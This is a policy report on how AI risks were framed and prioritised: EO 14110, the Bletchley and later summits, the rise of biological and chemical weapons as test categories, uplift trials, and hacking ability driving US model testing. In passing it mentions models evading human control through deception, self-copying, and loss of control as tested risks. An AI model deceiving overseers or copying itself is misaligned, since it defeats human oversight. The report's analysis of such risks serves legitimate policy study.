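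The money was also less restricted than its label suggested. Officials told GAO that they had found everyday uses for most of the equipment and training. Still, 31 of the 39 local departments that answered GAO's question disagreed that the federal programmes covered all hazards, and several said they were much more likely to face floods or wildfires than a terrorist with a chemical weapon. GAO did not choose its interviewees at random, so these numbers don't represent the whole country.

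Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast weeks after the audit came out. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the department's response might have been predicted from what local crews had told the auditors. Such a response would be a serious consequence of a badly chosen priority, but the audit can't establish that link. GAO had found it difficult to assess how any of the grants had affected first responders' readiness because there were no basic standards for their performance.

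## Present harms and catastrophic risks in the 2023 executive order and the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks concerning AI. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on AI safety. The officials who wrote the two texts had much the same evidence about AI, and both texts mention bias and weapons, but the texts attach quite different duties to these two kinds of danger.

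### Two framings that overlap

Entman's four functions of a frame help to distinguish the two approaches. Under the present-harm framing, the cause is usually an employer, lender or public office that relies on a flawed AI system. The wrong is an injustice to particular people, and the remedy is to enforce their rights against whoever used the system. Under the catastrophic framing, the cause is a very capable model that someone misuses or no one can control. The wrong is recklessness, and the remedy is to test the model before release. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, gave a stark version of the catastrophic framing by comparing extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

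The framings overlap because "present" describes when a harm happens and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. Present harms can occur on a vast scale. The Dutch tax authority, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and drove many of them into debt. A catastrophic risk can also be near, as it would be if a model already on sale could help somebody plan an attack on a power grid.

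### What the order required

The catastrophic half of the order rests on its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets these conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it learned from the data without human labels.
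- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, which had concerned security officials long before ChatGPT. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. The words "such as" leave the list open, but it does not mention discrimination. A model capable of these tasks meets the definition even if it has safeguards against them.

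It is hard to know before training whether a model will meet the last condition, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that capacity would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Probably no model released by October 2023 had reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

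Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order's general definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. But until the government issued guidance on testing, the order explicitly required companies to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. It did not explicitly require them to report the results of tests for racial bias.

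The other half of the order dealt with work, civil rights and privacy in everyday life. Biden told the Labor Department to publish practices for employers on job losses, pay and the data they collect about staff. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing, and other departments had to issue guidance on tenant screening, welfare benefits and hiring by federal contractors. The budget office had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and the National Science Foundation had to fund a research network on technology that protects personal data.

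Biden could compel developers to report because the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He had no comparable power to make every private company test its hiring software for bias. The order therefore relied on guidance about existing laws for much of the private sector, and it only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. This difference in force came at least as much from the powers Congress had already granted as from how the risks were framed. Framing may still have helped, since Biden could use the Act only by presenting powerful models as a matter of national defence.

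### What each half produced before and after the revocation

By October 2024, agencies had completed every action due in the first year, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Developers had reported their red-team results and training plans to the Commerce Department. The new US AI Safety Institute had agreements to test models from two leading developers before release, and the Energy Department had tested models for risks to nuclear security. From 2025, recipients of federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences. The White House listed its work on AI-generated sexual images under the same "safety and security" heading, although such images are a present harm.

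The reporting duty remained largely in its interim form under Biden. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required quarterly reports, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The rule was still a proposal two months later.

Work on present harms produced a great deal of guidance and a few binding rules. The health department required providers to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI to support decisions about care, and the consumer finance regulator approved a rule on fairness in automated home valuations. Funding included $23 million from the National Science Foundation for sharing data without exposing personal details.

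The budget office's rules for the government's own use of AI probably mattered most. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required agencies to identify AI that affected people's rights or safety. By 1 December 2024 they had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and get a review from someone who had not built it, or stop using it. If a system affected rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination and reduce it. These rules applied to systems that screened job applicants or tried to identify criminal suspects, regardless of how much computing power had gone into training them.

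Agencies could ask for extensions or waive requirements, and the main safeguards did not apply to the intelligence agencies. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, warned that exceptions for sensitive law-enforcement information might undermine the rules. In Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* (2024), the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler questioned whether agencies would disclose the AI they used. The Justice Department had listed only four uses of AI in 2023. It did not list facial recognition, although GAO had found that the department used it extensively.

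President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The budget office replaced Young's memo in April, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. The new memo merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single category, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test these systems in advance, write impact assessments, monitor performance and allow for human intervention, though they now had until April 2026 to comply.

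The label and the governing party both changed, but most of the required work stayed the same, which is evidence against a strong effect of framing, at least inside the government. However, the new list of high-impact uses left out election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The surviving safeguards that Brookings describes also don't include the separate duty to look for discrimination, which had depended on the "rights-impacting" label.

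### Bletchley's agenda and declaration

Britain's summit had a narrower scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* named two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and limited the event mainly to frontier models. In a speech quoted in *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak placed a complete loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

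Eight roundtables met on the summit's first day, four of them on risks. A session on integrating frontier AI into society covered bias, election disruption, crime and global inequality. *The UK AI Safety Summit tomorrow* quotes the official programme, which limited even that session to frontier models, so an older scoring system that unfairly refused people loans would have been off the agenda.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was broader. Its signatories recognised risks in housing, employment, health and justice, listed fairness, privacy and bias among the issues that needed attention, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". In a separate paragraph on frontier models, they expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warned of possible catastrophic harm, whether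 deliberate or not.

At Bletchley, frontier risk became a risk category in the sense used here, while the signatories only acknowledged bias. The difference is clearer in their plans for further work than in their expressions of concern. They welcomed what other international bodies were already doing about present harms, but for frontier risks they adopted an agenda of shared research, safety tests and national policies, and promised to meet again.

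The summit's work on frontier AI led to more action. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or laboratories endorsed a statement on safety testing. China had signed the declaration but did not endorse this statement. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed, and commissioned the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. None of these steps legally bound companies. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the chair's summary of the loss-of-control roundtable raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, but the declaration contained neither.

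### The dispute over what counts as existential

Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the summit's scope in a speech at the American embassy in London the day before she attended. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples included a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

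Harris used "existential" to describe harms that can destroy one family's life, such as a wrongful imprisonment, whereas the extinction statement concerned everyone's lives. Her examples do not show that the two harms are equally large, but her case for a definition of "AI safety" that covered the full range of risks did not require that. The measures she announced reflected this broad definition. They included the US AI Safety Institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropic foundations for purposes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

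More than 100 organisations and individuals had already told Sunak in an open letter that his summit was too narrow (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The signatories, who included Amnesty International and trade union federations from several countries, complained of "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems and pointed to people whom algorithms had fired or unfairly profiled for loans. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the people most affected had been left out.

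The critics had more than one reason to think the framings compete. The Bletchley summit had few seats and lasted two days, so a session on runaway models used time that could have gone to one on predictive policing. Which risks get priority also affects who counts as an expert. In a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technical methods alone cannot make AI safe and that technologists should not decide by themselves which risks count. Nelson had led the White House science office's work on the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy.

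Critics also suspected that distant dangers gave ministers an excuse to delay regulation. Ana Valdivia, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment* (2023), thought the roundtables had shown that Britain needed regulation, yet Sunak considered it too early to legislate. This is a fair criticism of the government, but it is weaker evidence that one framing prevailed over the other, because people worried about loss of control did not get a law from Sunak either.

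Others thought that one policy could serve both concerns. Britain's four national academies, in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, asked for systems to deal with immediate effects as well as longer-term existential risk. Some of the civil-society groups admitted to the summit explained how this might work. Their statement, published as AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, called action on present harms "the critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones. Independent tests, legal liability and regulators with powers to punish would help against both. Nelson and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, both signed the statement, so the two camps overlapped more than the argument suggested.

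Whether present harms and catastrophic risks compete for attention therefore depends partly on which remedy a government chooses. A regulator that can demand a company's records could investigate both a biased hiring system and a dangerous frontier model. But a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not help job applicants rejected by biased software, because hiring software needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power. Biden's order suggests that a large government can pursue both kinds of remedy at once, though it is not evidence of how much more attention each would have received alone. Survey experiments have found little sign that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, but they don't measure how ministers divide their time.

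### From Seoul to New Delhi

The hosts of the next three summits each changed the subject a little, and the results changed with it.

| Summit | Host's theme | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks would be intolerable, and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below that level |
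| Paris, February 2025 | Action, including jobs, culture and AI in the public interest | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Current AI, a public-interest partnership that began with $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact, under the headings people, planet and progress | A declaration that emphasised wide access to AI, and company promises to share findings on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

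South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, which kept the original theme and added two more. The companies' promises still concerned severe risks from frontier models and were more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley.

The break was sharper in Paris, where the United States and Britain both declined to sign the main statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance argued in his speech against excessive regulation and for the opportunities of AI, while the British government thought the statement did too little on national security and the practical side of global governance. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

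Models became considerably more capable between the Seoul and Paris summits, yet Paris added no promises about catastrophic risk comparable to Seoul's. If the size of the danger had decided the agenda, Paris would more likely have added them. The hosts' themes explain the results better, but the governments' own aims shaped those themes. France wanted investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of it around the time of the summit. India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. Both governments might have sought the same results whatever the summits were called.

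The earlier framing also continued in the work begun under it. Companies were due to publish their Seoul frameworks by the Paris summit, and several did. Editions of Bengio's review came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy just as the host government was giving more attention to inclusion, so by then the review and the summits covered different parts of the subject.

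### Washington and Bletchley compared

The order and the declaration offer something close to the comparison test, because officials labelled the same dangers differently in the same week. The order set deadlines for work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, while the countries at Bletchley adopted an agenda only for catastrophic risks. The dangers cannot have changed in two days, but the difference could be due to framing or to the different powers of a president and a summit. A president can give orders to departments of labour, housing and justice, whereas a summit has no departments and may sensibly concentrate on dangers that cross borders. Harris, who represented the same administration, accepted the narrower agenda at Bletchley.

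The timing test is less useful because governments encountered the catastrophic framing and new evidence of what models could do at almost the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the extinction statement followed in May, and the Bletchley summit took place in November. The later summits are stronger evidence that framing mattered, since their commitments moved away from catastrophic risk while models were improving. The budget office's rules are evidence against this, because most of them stayed in place after both the label and the president changed.

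## Why biological and chemical weapons became standard risk categories

The 2023 executive order treated help with biological and chemical weapons as a defining danger of powerful AI models. At that point, nobody had published a controlled experiment on whether a chatbot helps people plan such an attack. Weapons specialists, AI developers, donors and senators had shaped the category over the previous three years.

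### From a Swiss conference to the White House

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-design software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's scientists set their program to seek toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The scientists published a commentary on the experiment in 2022 and briefed the White House science office.

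The researchers neither made nor tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs, points out that they had shown how easily somebody could redirect such software, but not how toxic its proposals were. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had often failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulation could be premature. The experiment also concerned chemistry and specialised software, whereas most of the policy that followed concerned biology and chatbots.

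OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. More than 50 took part, from fields including law, fairness, chemistry and nuclear risk. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed twelve areas of concern, including the spread of weapons, false statements, privacy and economic effects. The testers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone would not be enough to build one, but might make some information easier to find. It also acknowledged that its way of finding experts had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

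Anthropic chose biology as the test project for a similar programme. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work over six months with biosecurity experts, who questioned the company's model without the usual monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, expert-level information, and larger models did so more often. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small but could become real within two or three years. It kept the details confidential, so the public had to rely on its summary.

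On 21 July 2023, seven companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would test any future model more powerful than those already released, and pay particular attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
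- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list included bias, and the companies separately promised to prioritise research on it. But weapons, which had been one of OpenAI's twelve concerns in March, were now the first of the five subjects listed. In September, more companies signed a second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It kept the heading for weapons but asked companies to consider each subject only where it was relevant to the model.

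Four days after the July announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted AI risks by when he expected them to arrive. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. Large-scale misuse, especially of biology, would follow in two to three years, and systems that people struggled to control would come later. He wanted national security risks to have "top priority in testing" because he considered them both severe and imminent. He said the tests could also cover bias and the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

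Amodei took the long-term risks seriously and had signed the extinction statement. But he told the senators that these risks were "hard to approach from a policy perspective" because they were abstract and distant, and that it might be best to tackle nearer dangers as practice. He recommended focusing on biological risks partly because he thought them dangerous and partly because governments could do something about them. This is unusually direct evidence that a category's usefulness to policymakers helped make it a top priority.

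### Donors, advisers and RAND

Biosecurity specialists were involved early. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been testing models for developers since February 2023, according to the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), which he gave to senators.

That October, the news outlet Politico reported on another group of promoters, in a story summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI and worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing at which Amodei testified. Critics feared that the network was steering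 Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows and their host offices chose the work, which included checking AI tools for fairness. Zwetsloot had also co-written the 2019 essay that criticised dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, so he would be an unlikely promoter of a category built on misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

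Politico also scrutinised RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Politico reported that December that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts for the executive order, particularly for the part on testing powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), adding that the order reflected all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny told Congress that RAND's safeguards include screening projects for conflicts of interest and disclosing who pays for published research.

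Cruz's letter is partisan and presents the order as a plan to censor speech. The six matching recommendations are also weaker evidence than they look, because developers and officials were already discussing similar tests that summer.

Others in government denied that donors had led them. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, came from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. He said in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) that he had answered only to the president and senior staff. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials were working on AI risks long before the donors' allies arrived in Washington.

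Open Philanthropy's money probably strengthened the category more than it created it. The foundation filed its $2,869,940 grant for the first fellows under both biosecurity and AI risk, so it was paying for expertise where the two subjects overlap. But weapons specialists sent the Swiss invitation two years before those fellows started. The foundation may also have chosen people who already shared its concerns, in which case it made their views more prominent without changing them.

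### Five possible reasons, and their limits

Severity is the most obvious reason biological and chemical weapons became standard risk categories. A virus can spread far beyond where it is released. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) emphasises this, along with the falling cost of laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. But the severity of an attack doesn't show how much AI adds to its probability. If a model adds almost nothing to that probability, it may do less harm through weapons than by making everyday fraud much easier. Severity also explains the inclusion of biological weapons better than that of chemical ones, whose effects stay fairly local.

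Biological knowledge is also easy to test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, advised the US standards agency NIST to combine fixed sets of questions, answers graded by another model, and practical tasks. A developer can repeat such tests on every new model. But an attacker needs materials, manual skill and persistence as well as knowledge. Easy tests may also exist because biological risk was already getting attention, since developers paid specialists to write many of them. Researchers had also been testing hiring decisions for discrimination for decades, by sending employers matched applications, yet discrimination did not become the top priority.

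In Stone's theory, a terrorist who consults a chatbot is about as clear a culprit as there could be, which makes the developer look like a bystander who can help by adding a filter. Fraudsters are equally clear culprits and far more numerous, yet fraud did not become a standard category in tests for dangerous capabilities.

Existing institutions made the subject easier for governments to take up. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, and defence and health agencies employed people who understood them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that national security was an area "that governments are naturally familiar with". Existing institutions may not be the whole explanation, however, because the United States also had agencies and laws against discrimination. The difference may be that an equality regulator can act against an employer that uses a biased system, whereas police may not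 find a terrorist until after the attack, so it makes more sense to intervene at the model. Familiarity with weapons also had the drawback of secrecy. Amodei gave the senators only a coarse summary in public and offered the rest in private briefings.

The final reason is that almost nobody objected. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described senators of both parties reacting to Amodei's testimony with the same concern. Companies gave up little by agreeing, since the July commitments were voluntary and hardly any paying customer wants help with a weapon. They could also agree without sharing the more dramatic fears about AI. Cohere signed the September version, though its co-founder Nick Frosst told VentureBeat that he did not think large language models posed an existential threat.

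Amodei warned the senators that rigorous tests might slow AI development substantially, so the agreement did not arise only because it demanded little of developers. It also lasted after President Trump revoked Biden's order. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan included tests for national security risks and stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The table gives a rough comparison of five dangers as they stood in the United States in 2023.

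| | Biology | Cyber misuse | Persuasion | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possibly millions of deaths | High, but victims can often restore systems | Uncertain, with small effects on many people | Serious for each victim and widespread | Possibly extreme, with disputed probability |
| Testability | Good for knowledge, poor for laboratory skill | Good, on practice networks | Good in experiments, poor in daily life | Good for a particular use, harder for a general model | Limited to early signs, such as self-copying |
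| Human culprit | Clear | Clear, though hard to catch | Sometimes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Agencies and law | Strong | Strong | Patchy, and free speech limits them | Strong, but aimed at users of AI | None dedicated to it |
| Agreement | Broad | Broad | Weak between the parties | Weak between the parties | Mixed |

Persuasion is a difficult risk category partly because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as Bengio and colleagues note. Politicians disagree even more. In his letter, Cruz treated federal concern about misinformation as a pretext for censorship.

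Biology and cyber misuse have almost the same profile, so these reasons do not explain why biology received more attention at first. Cyber misuse later overtook biology as a reason for federal testing. Discrimination was easier to test for than loss of control, and the laws against it were far stronger, but the companies' July list gave self-copying models the same weight as bias. Fear of a very large disaster therefore seems to have mattered more than the research on agenda setting would suggest. This is some evidence that danger, or at least danger as people imagined it in 2023, helps explain which risks received priority.

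### Four weapons under one heading

Defence planners group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together partly because the same specialist units respond to all four. The grouping makes much less sense for AI risk. A pathogen can multiply, while a chemical agent mostly harms people near its release. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material and would probably cause more contamination than deaths. A nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but it requires material that states guard closely, so good advice from an AI model would remove a smaller part of the difficulty.

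The risks grouped in this category also changed without any obvious change in the dangers. OpenAI's testers examined GPT-4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The July commitments left out nuclear risks, and the October order included them again, probably because it used the standard defence abbreviation, CBRN. Federal work on nuclear risks followed, although the Energy Department, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, might have tested AI models anyway.

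Developers have tested for all four CBRN risks, but not equally. Outside specialists tested the models described in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) with 30 questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A separate exercise on radiological and nuclear materials began with human testers and then studied whether the model gave people any advantage. Anthropic's strictest 2025 safeguards nominally covered all of CBRN, but the company concentrated first on biology. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities together and left nuclear and radiological ones for further research. Someone who sees "CBRN" on a list of completed tests could therefore easily overestimate what the developer examined.

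There are decent practical reasons to keep chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading. A few agencies hold most of the secret knowledge about all four, and a company can use similar filters to refuse requests about any of them. But because a pandemic could be so severe, grouping the weapons can make all four seem equally urgent. Most of the tests in the category are now in biology, although a chemistry experiment did much to establish it.

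### What the trials found

The first careful experiments came out after the executive order. RAND (2024) asked teams of three to role-play attackers planning a biological attack, using only unclassified information. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two AI models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without AI. But the main comparison included only twelve teams, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

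OpenAI published a larger experiment in January 2024, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage.

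OpenAI repeated the approach with its next major model, GPT-4o. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI and Gryphon designed questions on every main stage of creating a biological threat. Experts and novices answered them with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI rated the model's CBRN risk as low, although its tests for that risk were the most elaborate. The highest rating was medium, for persuasion.

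By 2025, Anthropic's models had gone within a year from doing worse than leading experts on a test of virology troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. The company also gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical errors. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education acquire such weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

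Having a written plan is still far from being able to carry it out in a laboratory. In a small 2024 pilot, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory tasks and saw no sign that Claude helped. The group without Claude also did surprisingly well, which suggests that the need for unwritten skills may be less of a barrier than many experts assumed.

The research group Active Site tested this on a larger scale in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of the participants who used AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who used the internet alone. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

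### Did later evidence justify the early choice?

Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well. He predicted in July 2023 that models might become seriously useful to attackers in two to three years, and the two companies tightened their safeguards about two years later. But he had warned of models that could "fill in all the missing pieces", whereas the companies acted because they could not rule out that their models would give a smaller degree of help. Anthropic, whose chief executive made the forecast, also designed many of the tests and judged the results.

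The category clearly came before the evidence. Biology was at the top of the companies' list in July 2023, the first controlled trials found little, and stronger results arrived only in 2025. It is therefore hard to argue that measured danger led to the category. The choice may still have been reasonable, since early preparation can be sensible, but it should be judged by what people could know at the time rather than by the 2025 results. They could know that models were improving quickly and that a successful attack could be catastrophic.

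Later evidence is even less useful for judging whether biology should have ranked above other dangers. By 2025, experiments with tens of thousands of participants had found that AI models could change people's political opinions, while the best laboratory trial in biology had found no clear effect. If the ranking had been based on measured effects, persuasion would have come above biology. Defenders of the decision to put biology first in 2023 can answer that even a small chance of a pandemic matters more than a shift in opinion. That may well be right, but it is an argument about severity that people could have made before anyone ran a trial.

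## How hacking ability became the trigger for US federal model testing

Hacking entered policy much as biology did, helped by a clear culprit, established agencies and workable tests. AI companies promised in July 2023 to test for it, and Biden's order that October listed it too. Models were poor at hacking in 2023 but had become very good at it by the spring of 2026. President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, then signed his own, under which hacking ability is the only danger that can bring a model under review.

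### From beginner to expert

Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks in 2024, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025.

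On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Mythos could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash a machine or take it over. Anthropic gave access to eleven large partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software first, and it discussed the model with US officials.

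Outside tests matter here because a company that calls its own product dangerous is also advertising it. The British institute found that Mythos completed 73 percent of expert-level tasks. It also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

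The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

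On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for people who defend critical infrastructure, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A source told Axios that the model's abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos, as reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The British institute had tested the general version, GPT-5.5, and concluded that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. If so, other developers would reach the same level of hacking skill without trying to.

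### The order that Trump called off

White House officials soon turned down Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was already using it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). In early May, the Commerce Department, which already had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

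Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the order to concern about systems such as Mythos. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

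*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also lobbied against the order. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another reason for the postponement, saying that several chief executives could not attend.

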